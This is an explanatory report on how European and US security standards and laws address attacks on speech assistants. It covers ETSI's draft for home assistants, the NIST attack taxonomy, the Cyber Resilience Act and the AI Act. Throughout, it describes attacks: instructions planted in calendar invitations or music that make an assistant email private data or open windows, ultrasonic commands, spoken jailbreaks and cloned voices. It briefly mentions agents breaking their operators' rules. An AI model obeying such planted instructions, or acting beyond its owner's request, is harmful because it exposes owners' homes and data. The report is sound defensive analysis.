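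The definitions are wider than these examples, which come from conventional software. Sanitisation means removing or altering parts of the input "that can lead to incidents". An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation fits that description, and the rule applies to it because the invitation arrives over the internet. A maker that passed such text to a language model without any safeguard would have trouble explaining how it complied.

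It is less clear whether the input rules apply to sound. The draft defines data as information in digital form, but speech becomes digital only inside the device, and clause 3.1 does not define "external data input". But clause 5.12.1 covers everything received through local communication, and a spoken command is local. The rules are probably best read as including the microphone, because otherwise they would not apply to a voice assistant's main input.

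The bigger weakness is that the test results depend on which pattern of input is accepted, and the draft doesn't set one for speech. Under clause 6.12.1, the tester checks that each interface that someone can use without being physically at the device has a validation mechanism, then sends input that does not match the accepted pattern and observes what happens. If a maker promised to reject commands carried by ultrasound, the tester would have to play some. But if the maker accepted any sound, an ultrasonic command would match the pattern and there would be nothing to test. A note in clause 5.12.1 allows for less specific patterns when the purpose is broad, as it is for conversation.

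Under clause 6.12.2, the tester sends input containing "common code injection patterns". One tester might take this to include instructions in ordinary language and play a recording that tells the assistant to email the owner's calendar to a stranger. Another might send only database commands, the draft's example. Both would be following the procedure, but they could reach different verdicts on the same product.

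Sanitising language is also much harder than sanitising database commands, which involves removing a known set of special characters and commands, because a malicious instruction can use the same words as a legitimate one. Makers would probably need a detector like those that Nasr and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks, so passing a test with a few well-known phrases would be weak evidence that a device resists malicious instructions.

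The rule against known vulnerabilities has the same gap. The assessor can compare a list of the product's software components with the EU's vulnerability database, or run a vulnerability scanner. Both methods work well for finding outdated software libraries but are unlikely to find that a model obeys instructions hidden in music. A product can also pass with known vulnerabilities if its maker is following a plan to fix them.

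Row 18 of the threat table concerns a user who unconsciously does something wrong. This could include the Gemini attack in which a user said "yes" without hearing the hidden request. The row's only countermeasure is to display security settings clearly on a screen, which would not have helped someone who was listening to the assistant.

### Can access control make up for this?

ETSI has a good answer to much of this criticism. The first row of the threat table covers an attacker who "(mis)uses" a function whose use can cause harm, whatever the method. If a door opens only after someone types a PIN on a phone, then shouting, ultrasound and commands hidden in nonsense words all fail because the attacker hasn't entered the PIN. ETSI therefore doesn't have to predict every trick, and a new one won't make the standard obsolete.

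Access control is also easier to test than a model's ability to recognise deception. If ordinary software checks the PIN and the model can't bypass it, a few attempts will usually show whether the check works. Makers can build such a check today, but nobody knows how to build a detector that catches every malicious instruction. Against a burglar outside the house, access control is probably better than filtering sound. Its strength depends on the kind of authentication, since a recording or cloned voice may fool a voice check.

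The argument is weaker for prompt injection, because the person using the assistant may be the real owner. Suppose the owner passes a voice check and asks for a summary of the day's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to open the windows. Access control would confirm that the owner was speaking, but the owner didn't ask for the windows to be opened. The draft requires authentication before a harmful function produces its result, but clause 5.6.2 doesn't specify how long before. Asking for a PIN before each harmful function would stop the attack. But a product could reasonably claim to comply if it authenticated the owner only at the start of a conversation and then trusted everything that followed, which would let the attack succeed.

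Least privilege, the rule that each permission must be necessary, can limit the damage from an attack. An assistant that never needs to open windows shouldn't have permission to do so. But people buy home assistants largely because they control many things, so the maker can justify a long list of permissions.

Access control does little against jailbreaks. An owner who persuades the assistant to explain how to make a weapon is authorised to use the assistant, and the information may be public, which would make the function Low. The table requires no authentication for Low functions in a house. It may be reasonable for a cybersecurity standard to leave out harmful answers, but a PASS gives buyers no evidence that the assistant resists jailbreaks.

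The remaining gap is therefore narrower than the words missing from the threat table suggest. The draft deals fairly well with outsiders who try to use dangerous functions, but poorly with attackers who misdirect an assistant that already has its owner's permission. ETSI could close much of this gap by requiring fresh confirmation for High functions and adding spoken and written instructions to the injection test.

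### Where the draft stands

In April 2026, ETSI published an interim version of the standard for early consultation and warned that it would probably change substantially before publication, planned for the second half of the year. The combined public enquiry and vote on the July version ran from 20 July to 12 October. TelecomTV's *ETSI launches approval process for 17 European Standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that this version was one of 17 drafts ETSI sent to 41 member organisations, including national standards bodies. Members could comment in this first phase of the approval procedure, so the requirements described here may still change.

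The European Commission asked for the standard by 30 October 2026, only 18 days after the enquiry closed. If the comments required substantial changes, ETSI would probably have missed the deadline. CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards supporting the EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives a looser schedule, with approval of the 17 drafts expected between September and November, depending on the standard.

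The draft proposes that national bodies announce the final text within three months of ETSI publishing it and adopt it as a national standard within another six. Germany already opened a project in August to adopt the text as DIN EN 304631.

A product that follows the standard will be presumed to meet the Cyber Resilience Act only once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and only while that citation remains in place. National adoption alone is not enough, and the draft gives no date for the citation.

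## What do the general security standards for AI require?

ETSI's draft for home assistants barely tests whether sound can deceive them. The general security standards for AI are useful, but none contains a ready-made speech test that a regulator could borrow to fill this gap. ETSI's baseline standard for AI requires companies to test their systems but lets them choose the attacks. A separate ETSI report describes test methods, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies a common vocabulary for attacks.

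### Thirteen principles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, applies to AI systems in general, including generative ones, but is not meant for academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory. ETSI published an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard has no annex linking its provisions to a particular law, so following it does not in itself create a presumption that a product complies with the law.

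The standard divides duties among several roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control the data it uses. One company can have more than one role. A company that buys a language model and builds a smart speaker around it would probably be both a developer and a system operator. The model's supplier would also be a developer, and the family that buys the speaker are end users.

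| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
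| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Not stated, but mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes | Developers, operators |
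| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

### Testing and monitoring

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Principle 9, on testing, has two requirements. Developers shall ensure that whatever they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". Operators shall test the system before deploying it, with support from the developers.

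The other four provisions of Principle 9 are recommendations. Developers and operators should use independent security testers with relevant skills, and developers should share their findings with operators. Developers should also check that a model's outputs don't allow operators or users to reverse-engineer private details of the model, or give them "unintended influence over the system".

Neither requirement specifies which attacks to try, how many attempts to make or what result is good enough. A company could play its smart speaker ten recordings of harmful requests, find that it refused them all, and claim to have met both requirements. Even if the ten attempts were independent, the true attack success rate could be as high as 26%. Principle 9 also doesn't require the tests to match the threats the company identified under Principle 3, though an assessor might object if the company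 ignored them.

The recommendation on unintended influence is the closest Principle 9 comes to a test for jailbreaks. But it mentions only operators and end users, not others, such as an advertiser whose broadcast sets off a smart speaker.

Principle 12, on monitoring, requires only that operators log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. It recommends that operators also analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. It also recommends that both operators and developers watch for changes in performance that could affect security, and monitor the model's internal states where this would help. The detector that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested monitored internal states by measuring how much weight a model gave to an audio clip.

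A company can therefore comply with Principle 12 by keeping logs that nobody reads. It can also choose what to log, which matters for speech because an ultrasonic command looks like any other request in a transcript. A stored recording would let an investigator hear a command that nobody in the room heard, but it would also preserve a family's private conversations. ETSI's draft for home assistants is more specific, listing which events to log and how long to keep the logs.

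### A duty to withstand attacks

Principle 2 appears to require much more. Developers and operators must build systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and failures. Taken literally, this means that an assistant would not comply if even one attack succeeded against it. None of the models attacked in the experiments described so far would pass. ETSI probably doesn't intend this, because a provision under Principle 3 states that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. But the standard doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so an assessor has no limit to apply.

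The standard defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" that cause errors or unintended outcomes. Altered recordings, jailbreaks and planted instructions fit this definition. The neighbour's shout of "Hey Siri, unlock the front door" fits less easily, because it was an ordinary sentence that the software understood correctly. Another provision limits the assistant's permissions on other systems to those it needs, but an assistant used to unlock doors needs permission to do so. To stop the neighbour, a maker would need access control like that in ETSI's draft for home assistants.

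Some less prominent provisions could be more useful for speech. For example, developers must manage the risks of functions that a product doesn't need. The standard's example is a model that accepts several types of input in a product that uses only one. A smart speaker might contain a model that also accepts text and images. Krishnan and colleagues found that attacks on text and sound together can work far better than attacks on either alone, so closing the unused inputs would be a sensible precaution.

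Developers and operators also have to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. A smart speaker company therefore can't rely on the model supplier's results alone. This requirement is useful because the supplier may have tested only typed requests.

The strongest of these provisions requires developers to tell operators about threats that developers cannot resolve, and operators to tell end users. Nobody knows how to prevent every prompt injection, so on a plain reading, the maker of an assistant that summarises meetings would have to warn customers that a voice in the background might take control of it. The standard recommends that the warning describe the possible impact and what to do about it. An owner who received such a warning might decide not to connect the assistant to the front door lock.

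### Turning principles into verdicts

The standard refers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions. The principles don't cover this step. But the standard lists TS 104 216 among references that are "not required for conformance", so two assessors could use different methods and reach different verdicts on the same product.

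ETSI's technical report *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes methods for generating test inputs, deciding when to stop testing, and judging whether the system passed. Testers can choose among these methods, and the report imposes no requirements.

The report lists 19 attack techniques for generating inputs. Twelve require full knowledge of the model and seven require none. Some, such as "rotation and translation", clearly come from image recognition. Others carry over to sound because they calculate which small changes to the input will move the output in the desired direction. One of these is Carlini and Wagner's attack on image recognition. They used a similar approach to fool DeepSpeech.

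One way to decide when to stop is to measure how much of the neural network the test has exercised:

neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one test input) / (all neurons)

If 500 recordings activate 9,000 of a recogniser's 10,000 neurons, the coverage is 90%. Coverage can show that a test has left parts of the network untouched, but it is weak evidence of security, because 500 ordinary questions about the weather in a variety of voices might produce high coverage without including any attacks.

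The report also lists the Lipschitz constant, *L*, which limits how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a recogniser gives each possible command a score and picks the highest. If an attacker changes the input by an amount ε, no score can rise or fall by more than *L* × ε. The attacker could lower the correct command's score by that much and raise a rival's by the same amount, so the decision is safe if

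lead of the correct command > 2 × *L* × ε

With *L* = 10 and ε = 0.01, a lead of more than 0.2 is enough. This guarantee is proven, but like the certificates from randomised smoothing, it covers only small changes to an existing input. For large networks, the values of *L* that people can calculate are often too high for the guarantee to be useful.

Deciding whether a system passed a test is difficult when nobody knows the correct output in advance, which ETSI calls the test oracle problem. Differential testing gets around it by giving the same input to several models and looking for disagreement. Metamorphic testing checks a relationship that should hold between outputs. For instance, adding a slight echo to a recording shouldn't change the transcript, and a tester can check this without knowing what the recording says. Testers can therefore run a recogniser on thousands of recordings with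 little effort. This doesn't show whether the assistant should have obeyed a command, since a recogniser that transcribed the owner and an intruder identically would pass.

The report covers only individual machine-learning components. It says testers also need to check how components work together, but doesn't cover how to do so. This is a serious limitation for speech assistants, because several of the attacks exploit the connections between parts. Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone, and the attack on Gemini's notifications exploited what the assistant left out of its spoken reply. Thorough tests of the recogniser and the language model alone could miss both attacks.

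### A vocabulary for attacks

Laboratories that want to compare results need to use the same names for the same attacks. NIST has worked on shared terminology since at least 2019, when Tabassi, Burns and colleagues published a first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST issued a successor, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025, restructuring the section on generative AI.

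The revised edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The document is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how people use the system.

Each class of attack has a code, so a laboratory can state exactly which classes it tried. The document doesn't classify attacks on speech assistants individually, but these are the nearest matches:

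| Attack on a speech assistant | Nearest NIST class |
|---|---|
| Altered recording that the recogniser gets wrong | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| Spoken jailbreak | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) |
| Instructions planted in overheard sound | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |
| Planted instructions that make the assistant email a private calendar | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |
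| Recording or clone of the owner's voice | No class of its own |
| Stranger shouting "unlock the front door" | None |

Many people use "prompt injection" only for instructions planted by someone other than the user, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. The phrase "resisted prompt injection" in a test report could therefore mean two different things, and quoting NIST's code for the attack would prevent this ambiguity.

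The codes are too broad to describe a test completely. For example, evasion covers both feeding a file directly into a recogniser and playing sound across a room, which is much harder. The gaps in the last two rows are understandable, because the taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and a stranger who shouts a command doesn't need to do that. But those rows include the easiest ways to attack a smart speaker.

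The 2025 edition says little about audio. Its section on types of data has one sentence on the subject, which mentions that researchers have attacked audio systems and text generated from audio. The discussion of models that accept several types of input is more helpful, because Vassilev and colleagues warn there that a defence designed for attacks on one type of input is unlikely to withstand attacks on several at once.

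They also cover the risks of compressed models, which matter for home devices. Developers often store a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on a phone or other small device. The compressed model keeps the original's weaknesses and can gain new ones from the loss of precision. In one line of research, a language model that seemed harmless at full precision became harmful once compressed. A laboratory should therefore test the version inside the smart speaker rather than the larger one on the developer's servers.

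### Advice on evaluation

Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, and that they measure its drawbacks as well as its benefits. They suggest plotting the two together. One defence clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

By that rule, none of the three set-ups that Feng and colleagues tested is better than another, because the ones that stopped more attacks on average also refused more harmless requests. Choosing between them means deciding how many such refusals an owner should tolerate, which more testing won't settle.

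Testing also has a theoretical limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes a harmful answer rarer without eliminating it will therefore always leave some prompt that produces it. Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing worthwhile because it can block many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most people. But they suggest that organisations which trust models with high-stakes decisions may need other measures too. If an assistant can unlock a front door, one such measure is a PIN checked by ordinary software.

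Their advice on prompt injection is similar. They say designers may want to assume that any model exposed to untrusted material can be attacked, because no current defence stops every technique. A designer could use several models with different permissions, so that the one that listens to a recorded meeting can't also operate the windows. This approach transfers easily to speech because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

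### The 2026 draft and "SI systems"

Hamin and four co-authors (2026) published a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, now numbered SP 2400-102, on 9 November. Comments are due by 18 December. The abstract is almost the same as in 2025, except that "SI systems" has replaced "AI systems".

On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in most new documents. The new term does not indicate how capable a system is. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it includes everything in the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so an ordinary smart speaker is an SI system.

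Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Wiley also notes that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards. A company that follows both ETSI and NIST will have to remember that ETSI's "AI system" and NIST's "SI system" can refer to the same product.

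The more important change is the attention to agents, systems that use a model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents and describes research on their security as early-stage. In January 2026, NIST requested information about the new risks that arise when a machine-learning model is part of an agent (Federal Register, 2026). According to NIST (2026), the November draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them.

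Many speech assistants are now agents. Once an assistant can make payments and unlock doors, planted instructions can trigger those actions as well as change its answers, so an index of attacks on agents should suit speech assistants better than the 2025 list. NIST's announcement and the draft's abstract don't mention sound, although one of the draft's authors works for ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. Speech researchers can ask until 18 December for the final edition to cover cloned voices and over-the-air attacks.

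NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards, without direction from the operator or "any adversarial source". This definition excludes cases such as an assistant opening the windows because an attacker planted an instruction in an invitation. The practices on monitoring and keeping evidence could still help a company investigate such an attack.

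### International standards and the AI Act

ISO and the IEC have concentrated on mathematical methods. In 2021 they published the first part of their 24029 series, an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined range. For a speech recogniser, the range might be all recordings that differ from an original by less than a set amount.

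Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, but only within that range. Vassilev and colleagues say that formal methods are very expensive and that researchers still need to make them work on today's large models. A proof is therefore more realistic for a small wake-word detector than for an audio language model.

In 2025, ISO and the IEC were also drafting ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, and a document on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Red teaming is closer to what speech assistants need, because testers can change their approach when an attack fails.

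The other two recognised European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were working on standards for the EU's AI Act in the same year, including standards for Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which would include adversarial audio. Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so even a demanding standard might not apply to an ordinary smart speaker.

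### What carries over to speech

The published documents differ in what they ask of a tester:

| Document | Names attacks? | Prescribes a test? | Sets a pass mark? | Requires an outside tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A few | Requires testing but no particular method | No | No, but recommends one |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | 19 techniques | Offers methods but requires none | No | No |
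| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Yes, with codes | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No | Describes methods of proof | No | No |

A general standard can reasonably omit a pass mark, because a system that recommends films can fail far more often than one that unlocks doors, and a single limit would be either too strict or too lax. A standard for one type of product can be more precise, as the voice-check limits in ETSI's draft for home assistants show. The failure to require an outside tester is harder to defend, since a tester's independence doesn't depend on the type of product.

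The rules about organisations apply to speech assistants with little change. A company can assign responsibilities, disclose unresolved threats and repeat a supplier's tests whether its product takes text or speech. The attack techniques need more adaptation because many of them limit the size of the change to the input. For sound, the size of a change doesn't reliably predict whether people will notice it. A faint whistle in a quiet room may be obvious, while a much stronger change can go unheard beneath loud speech. A speech test would have to limit how audible the change is, and ideally check this with listeners.

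Rules about access also need adapting for speech assistants. ETSI requires developers who offer a programming interface to outside customers to protect it against attack, and suggests limiting how quickly customers can send requests. That would slow an attacker who sends thousands of audio files over the internet, but not one who plays sounds through a loudspeaker outside a window, because those sounds reach the assistant through its microphone. The maker would have to limit attempts through the microphone as well, without locking out an owner whose children repeatedly shout at the device.

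## Which laws require robustness, and which regulators enforce them?

Makers must obey the law where they sell, even if they ignore voluntary standards. The European Union has the strictest rules, most of which take effect in December 2027. The United States relies mainly on a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices, and the United Kingdom requires little more than adequate passwords and basic information for buyers. None of the three sets a maximum success rate for attacks on speech assistants.

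The effect of these laws depends on the product, so this section uses two examples. One is a smart speaker that can unlock the front door and uses a language model its maker rents from another company. The other is an assistant built into a phone, where one company makes the phone, the assistant and the model.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and takes full effect on 11 December 2027. It lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products, which face stricter assessment than ordinary ones, and places them in class I, the lower of two classes.

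*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the home assistant category, which includes smart speakers and standalone assistants. A product belongs to it only if being a home assistant is its core function. Under the regulation, a smartphone generally doesn't count as an operating system, even though it contains one, because its core function is different. Similarly, a built-in assistant probably doesn't make a phone a home assistant.

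Some assistants fall outside the Act altogether. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the Commission's final guidance, explains that an app installed on a phone is covered but a service used only through a web browser generally is not. The same assistant could therefore face different rules depending on how people reach it:

| Form of the assistant | Covered by the Act? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
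| Smart speaker | Yes | Important product, class I |
| Separate phone app that controls home devices | Yes | Important product, class I |
| Built into a phone | Yes, as part of the phone | Probably an ordinary product |
| Website | Generally no | None |

Phone assistants and smart speakers have to meet the same security requirements, but a phone's maker has more freedom in how to show that its product meets them. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk. A phone assistant can unlock the same door as a smart speaker, and people carry it into cafés and trains, where strangers can talk to it.

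The Act also covers cloud software that the product needs, if the maker developed it or is responsible for its development. For the phone, this would include the company's own language model when it runs on a server. The speaker's rented model is a harder case, because the Act does not cover cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility. The speaker's maker must still assess the risks to the whole product, but the model's supplier may have no duties under the Act, even though the model is the part that follows planted instructions.

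### What the Act requires

The security requirements are general, and none mentions sound. Products must prevent unauthorised access, which covers a stranger shouting at the door or playing a recording of the owner. They must also protect commands against "manipulation or modification not authorised by the user", which arguably covers an altered recording that makes the assistant hear "unlock" when the owner said something else. Neither requirement fits a jailbreak well, because the person manipulating the assistant is its user.

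Makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as weaknesses that an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A weakness that can be exploited from a loudspeaker across the room would probably qualify, but one that researchers can exploit only by feeding files into a model might not.

If read strictly, this rule would keep most assistants that read messages or calendar invitations off the market, because nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection. But the detailed requirements apply "where applicable", based on the maker's own risk assessment. A maker could argue that a typed PIN makes the remaining weakness impractical to exploit, and a regulator could reasonably disagree, because the Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

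A smart speaker that reaches the EU market before 11 December 2027 has to meet these requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Until then, an older EU law on radio equipment provides some protection. Since August 2025, it has required internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data, and to guard against fraud if they handle payments.

### When an outside body has to assess the product

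Makers of ordinary products may assess their own products. The maker of a class I product can do so only if it fully applies a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, a set of technical rules from the Commission, or a suitable EU certification scheme. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. The notified body either examines the product's design or approves and monitors the maker's quality system.

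Once the Commission cites ETSI's standard for home assistants, the smart speaker's maker can follow it and assess its own product. If the final text resembles the July draft, the maker could do this without testing the speaker against ultrasound. A competitor that ignored the standard and designed a tougher test would have to pay for an outside assessment. It could avoid this by following the standard and also running its own test, but it would get no legal benefit from the extra work.

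Following the standard gives a maker a presumption of conformity only with the requirements that the standard covers. A regulator could therefore argue that a standard with good rules on passwords and permissions doesn't cover the manipulation of spoken commands.

If the Commission hasn't cited the standard by December 2027, makers of home assistants will need to use notified bodies unless another recognised route is available. Under the Act, EU countries must try to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to book early because capacity is limited.

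Buyers can't always tell from the box whether a notified body assessed a speaker. The CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, includes the body's number only if the body assessed the maker's full quality system. If the body examined the design instead, the mark looks the same as on a self-assessed product. The declaration of conformity names the body, but few people read it before buying a speaker.

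Open-source assistants get an exception. Their makers may assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation, which at least lets outsiders check the work.

### What makers have to report

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect. They report through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each report goes to the agency and to the national incident response teams in countries where the product is available.

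If the speaker's maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that burglars have been unlocking doors with cloned voices, it has to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification. The maker also has to inform affected customers, who could then switch off voice unlocking.

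The 14-day limit suits conventional software flaws, which a maker can usually patch. A maker that never finds a way to reduce a prompt injection risk does not have to send the final report on that vulnerability. But it would find it hard to justify not sending the report if it could switch off the dangerous function, since that is also a mitigating measure.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a demonstration by researchers doesn't trigger the duty to report. SafeBreach's work on Gemini's notifications, for example, would not have qualified. Researchers and makers can report such weaknesses voluntarily.

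This threshold keeps regulators from receiving too many reports about laboratory attacks, but official figures will probably understate the problem because a spoken attack may leave little evidence.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance clarifies that makers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, so the duty still covers old speakers. Makers must report a flaw in another company's component only if someone has exploited it in their own product. If someone attacks one assistant, another company that uses the same model might therefore not have to report the attack.

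### Who enforces the Act

Each EU country appoints a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate products that appear to pose a significant risk, and order a maker to fix, withdraw or recall them. The authorities must also run coordinated checks on chosen types of product, and may buy samples anonymously. A check on smart speakers could include playing recordings of an owner's voice, even if the harmonised standard doesn't require that test.

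The authorities can also act against a product that complies with the Act if it still poses a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or safety or another public interest. This power is useful when a standard is weak. For example, an authority could order changes to a smart speaker that passed every required test but opened doors for anyone with a cloned voice.

A company that fails to meet the security or reporting requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for using the wrong assessment procedure is €10 million or 2%. Small companies must also report, but they cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

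A country can't make its own speech test a condition of sale, because the Act bars national cybersecurity requirements on matters it already covers. Buyers can set stricter requirements, however. For example, a hospital buying speech assistants for its wards could require an over-the-air test in the contract.

Owners may also be able to sue. New EU product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treat software as a product. Courts will have to consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it is less clear that they would cover belongings stolen in a burglary.

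### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring adversarial robustness by name, but Article 15 puts attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err under "cybersecurity". Its rules on "robustness" mainly concern errors and faults, so a company that says its assistant meets the Act's robustness requirement may mean what engineers call reliability.

The cybersecurity rule requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Planted instructions and altered recordings fit this description. A jailbreak fits less well, because a user is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

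Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that systems intended only for user assistance or convenience are not safety components. An ordinary smart speaker is therefore outside this group. A speaker whose voice check was sold as protection against burglars would be more likely to qualify, but it would also have to need third-party assessment under the listed product laws.

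The other group consists of particular uses, a few of which involve speech. A voice system that sorts emergency calls by urgency is high-risk, as is one that infers people's emotions from their voices. A voice check that only confirms a person's claimed identity is specifically excluded from the biometric category, so it can avoid Article 15. The Commission's guidance on classification could clarify some borderline cases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026.

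The EU has delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because companies needed standards to follow. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The original deadlines were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

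The two Acts overlap for the few assistants that are both high-risk and connected products. Such a product counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity rules if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer avoids a second round of paperwork but must still deal with adversarial inputs.

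### Article 55 and the models behind assistants

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model adversarially and document the results, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

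This is the EU's clearest legal duty to test a model by attacking it, and it covers jailbreaks, which the product rules largely miss. But the tests have to cover systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to society. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models concentrates on risks such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A provider could test thoroughly for these without checking whether a recording can make an assistant open a lock. A flaw that let one broadcast control millions of assistants would be more likely to count as a systemic risk.

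The provider also doesn't have to test the finished assistant. In the two examples, the Article 55 duty would fall on the phone company, if its model is large enough, and on the supplier of the speaker's model. The speaker's maker would have no such duty unless it changed the model enough to become a provider itself.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission's AI Office enforces it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

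The Digital Omnibus also refines who supervises the assistants built on these models. The AI Office generally has exclusive responsibility when the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both the model and the system. It would supervise the phone assistant, while a national authority would supervise the speaker. For an ordinary assistant, however, either regulator could enforce little under the AI Act beyond general prohibitions and duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. National authorities still enforce the Cyber Resilience Act in both cases.

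### The United States

No US federal law sets a robustness test for speech assistants. A voluntary federal framework from August 2026 tests AI models' ability to hack other systems, but not their resistance to attack.

The main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. A maker that promised "only your voice can unlock the door" would need evidence, and a test using only strangers' ordinary voices would not be enough.

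The FTC has applied this reasoning to spoofing. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software used in home security products, of claiming without adequate evidence that photos or videos could not fool its system. The settlement barred the company from misrepresenting how well its software detects spoofing. The same argument would easily extend to recordings and cloned voices.

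But the FTC can't accuse a company of making false claims about recordings if it made none. The agency would instead have to show that the product was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the product's benefits. This can be difficult. In 2017, a court dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, because the agency had not identified consumers who had been harmed, but it let some of the deception claims continue. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments.

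The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It can obtain an order, and a company that breaks it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Some specific laws give the FTC stronger powers. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it broke a children's privacy law by keeping children's recordings from Alexa. The case did not require Alexa to resist attacks.

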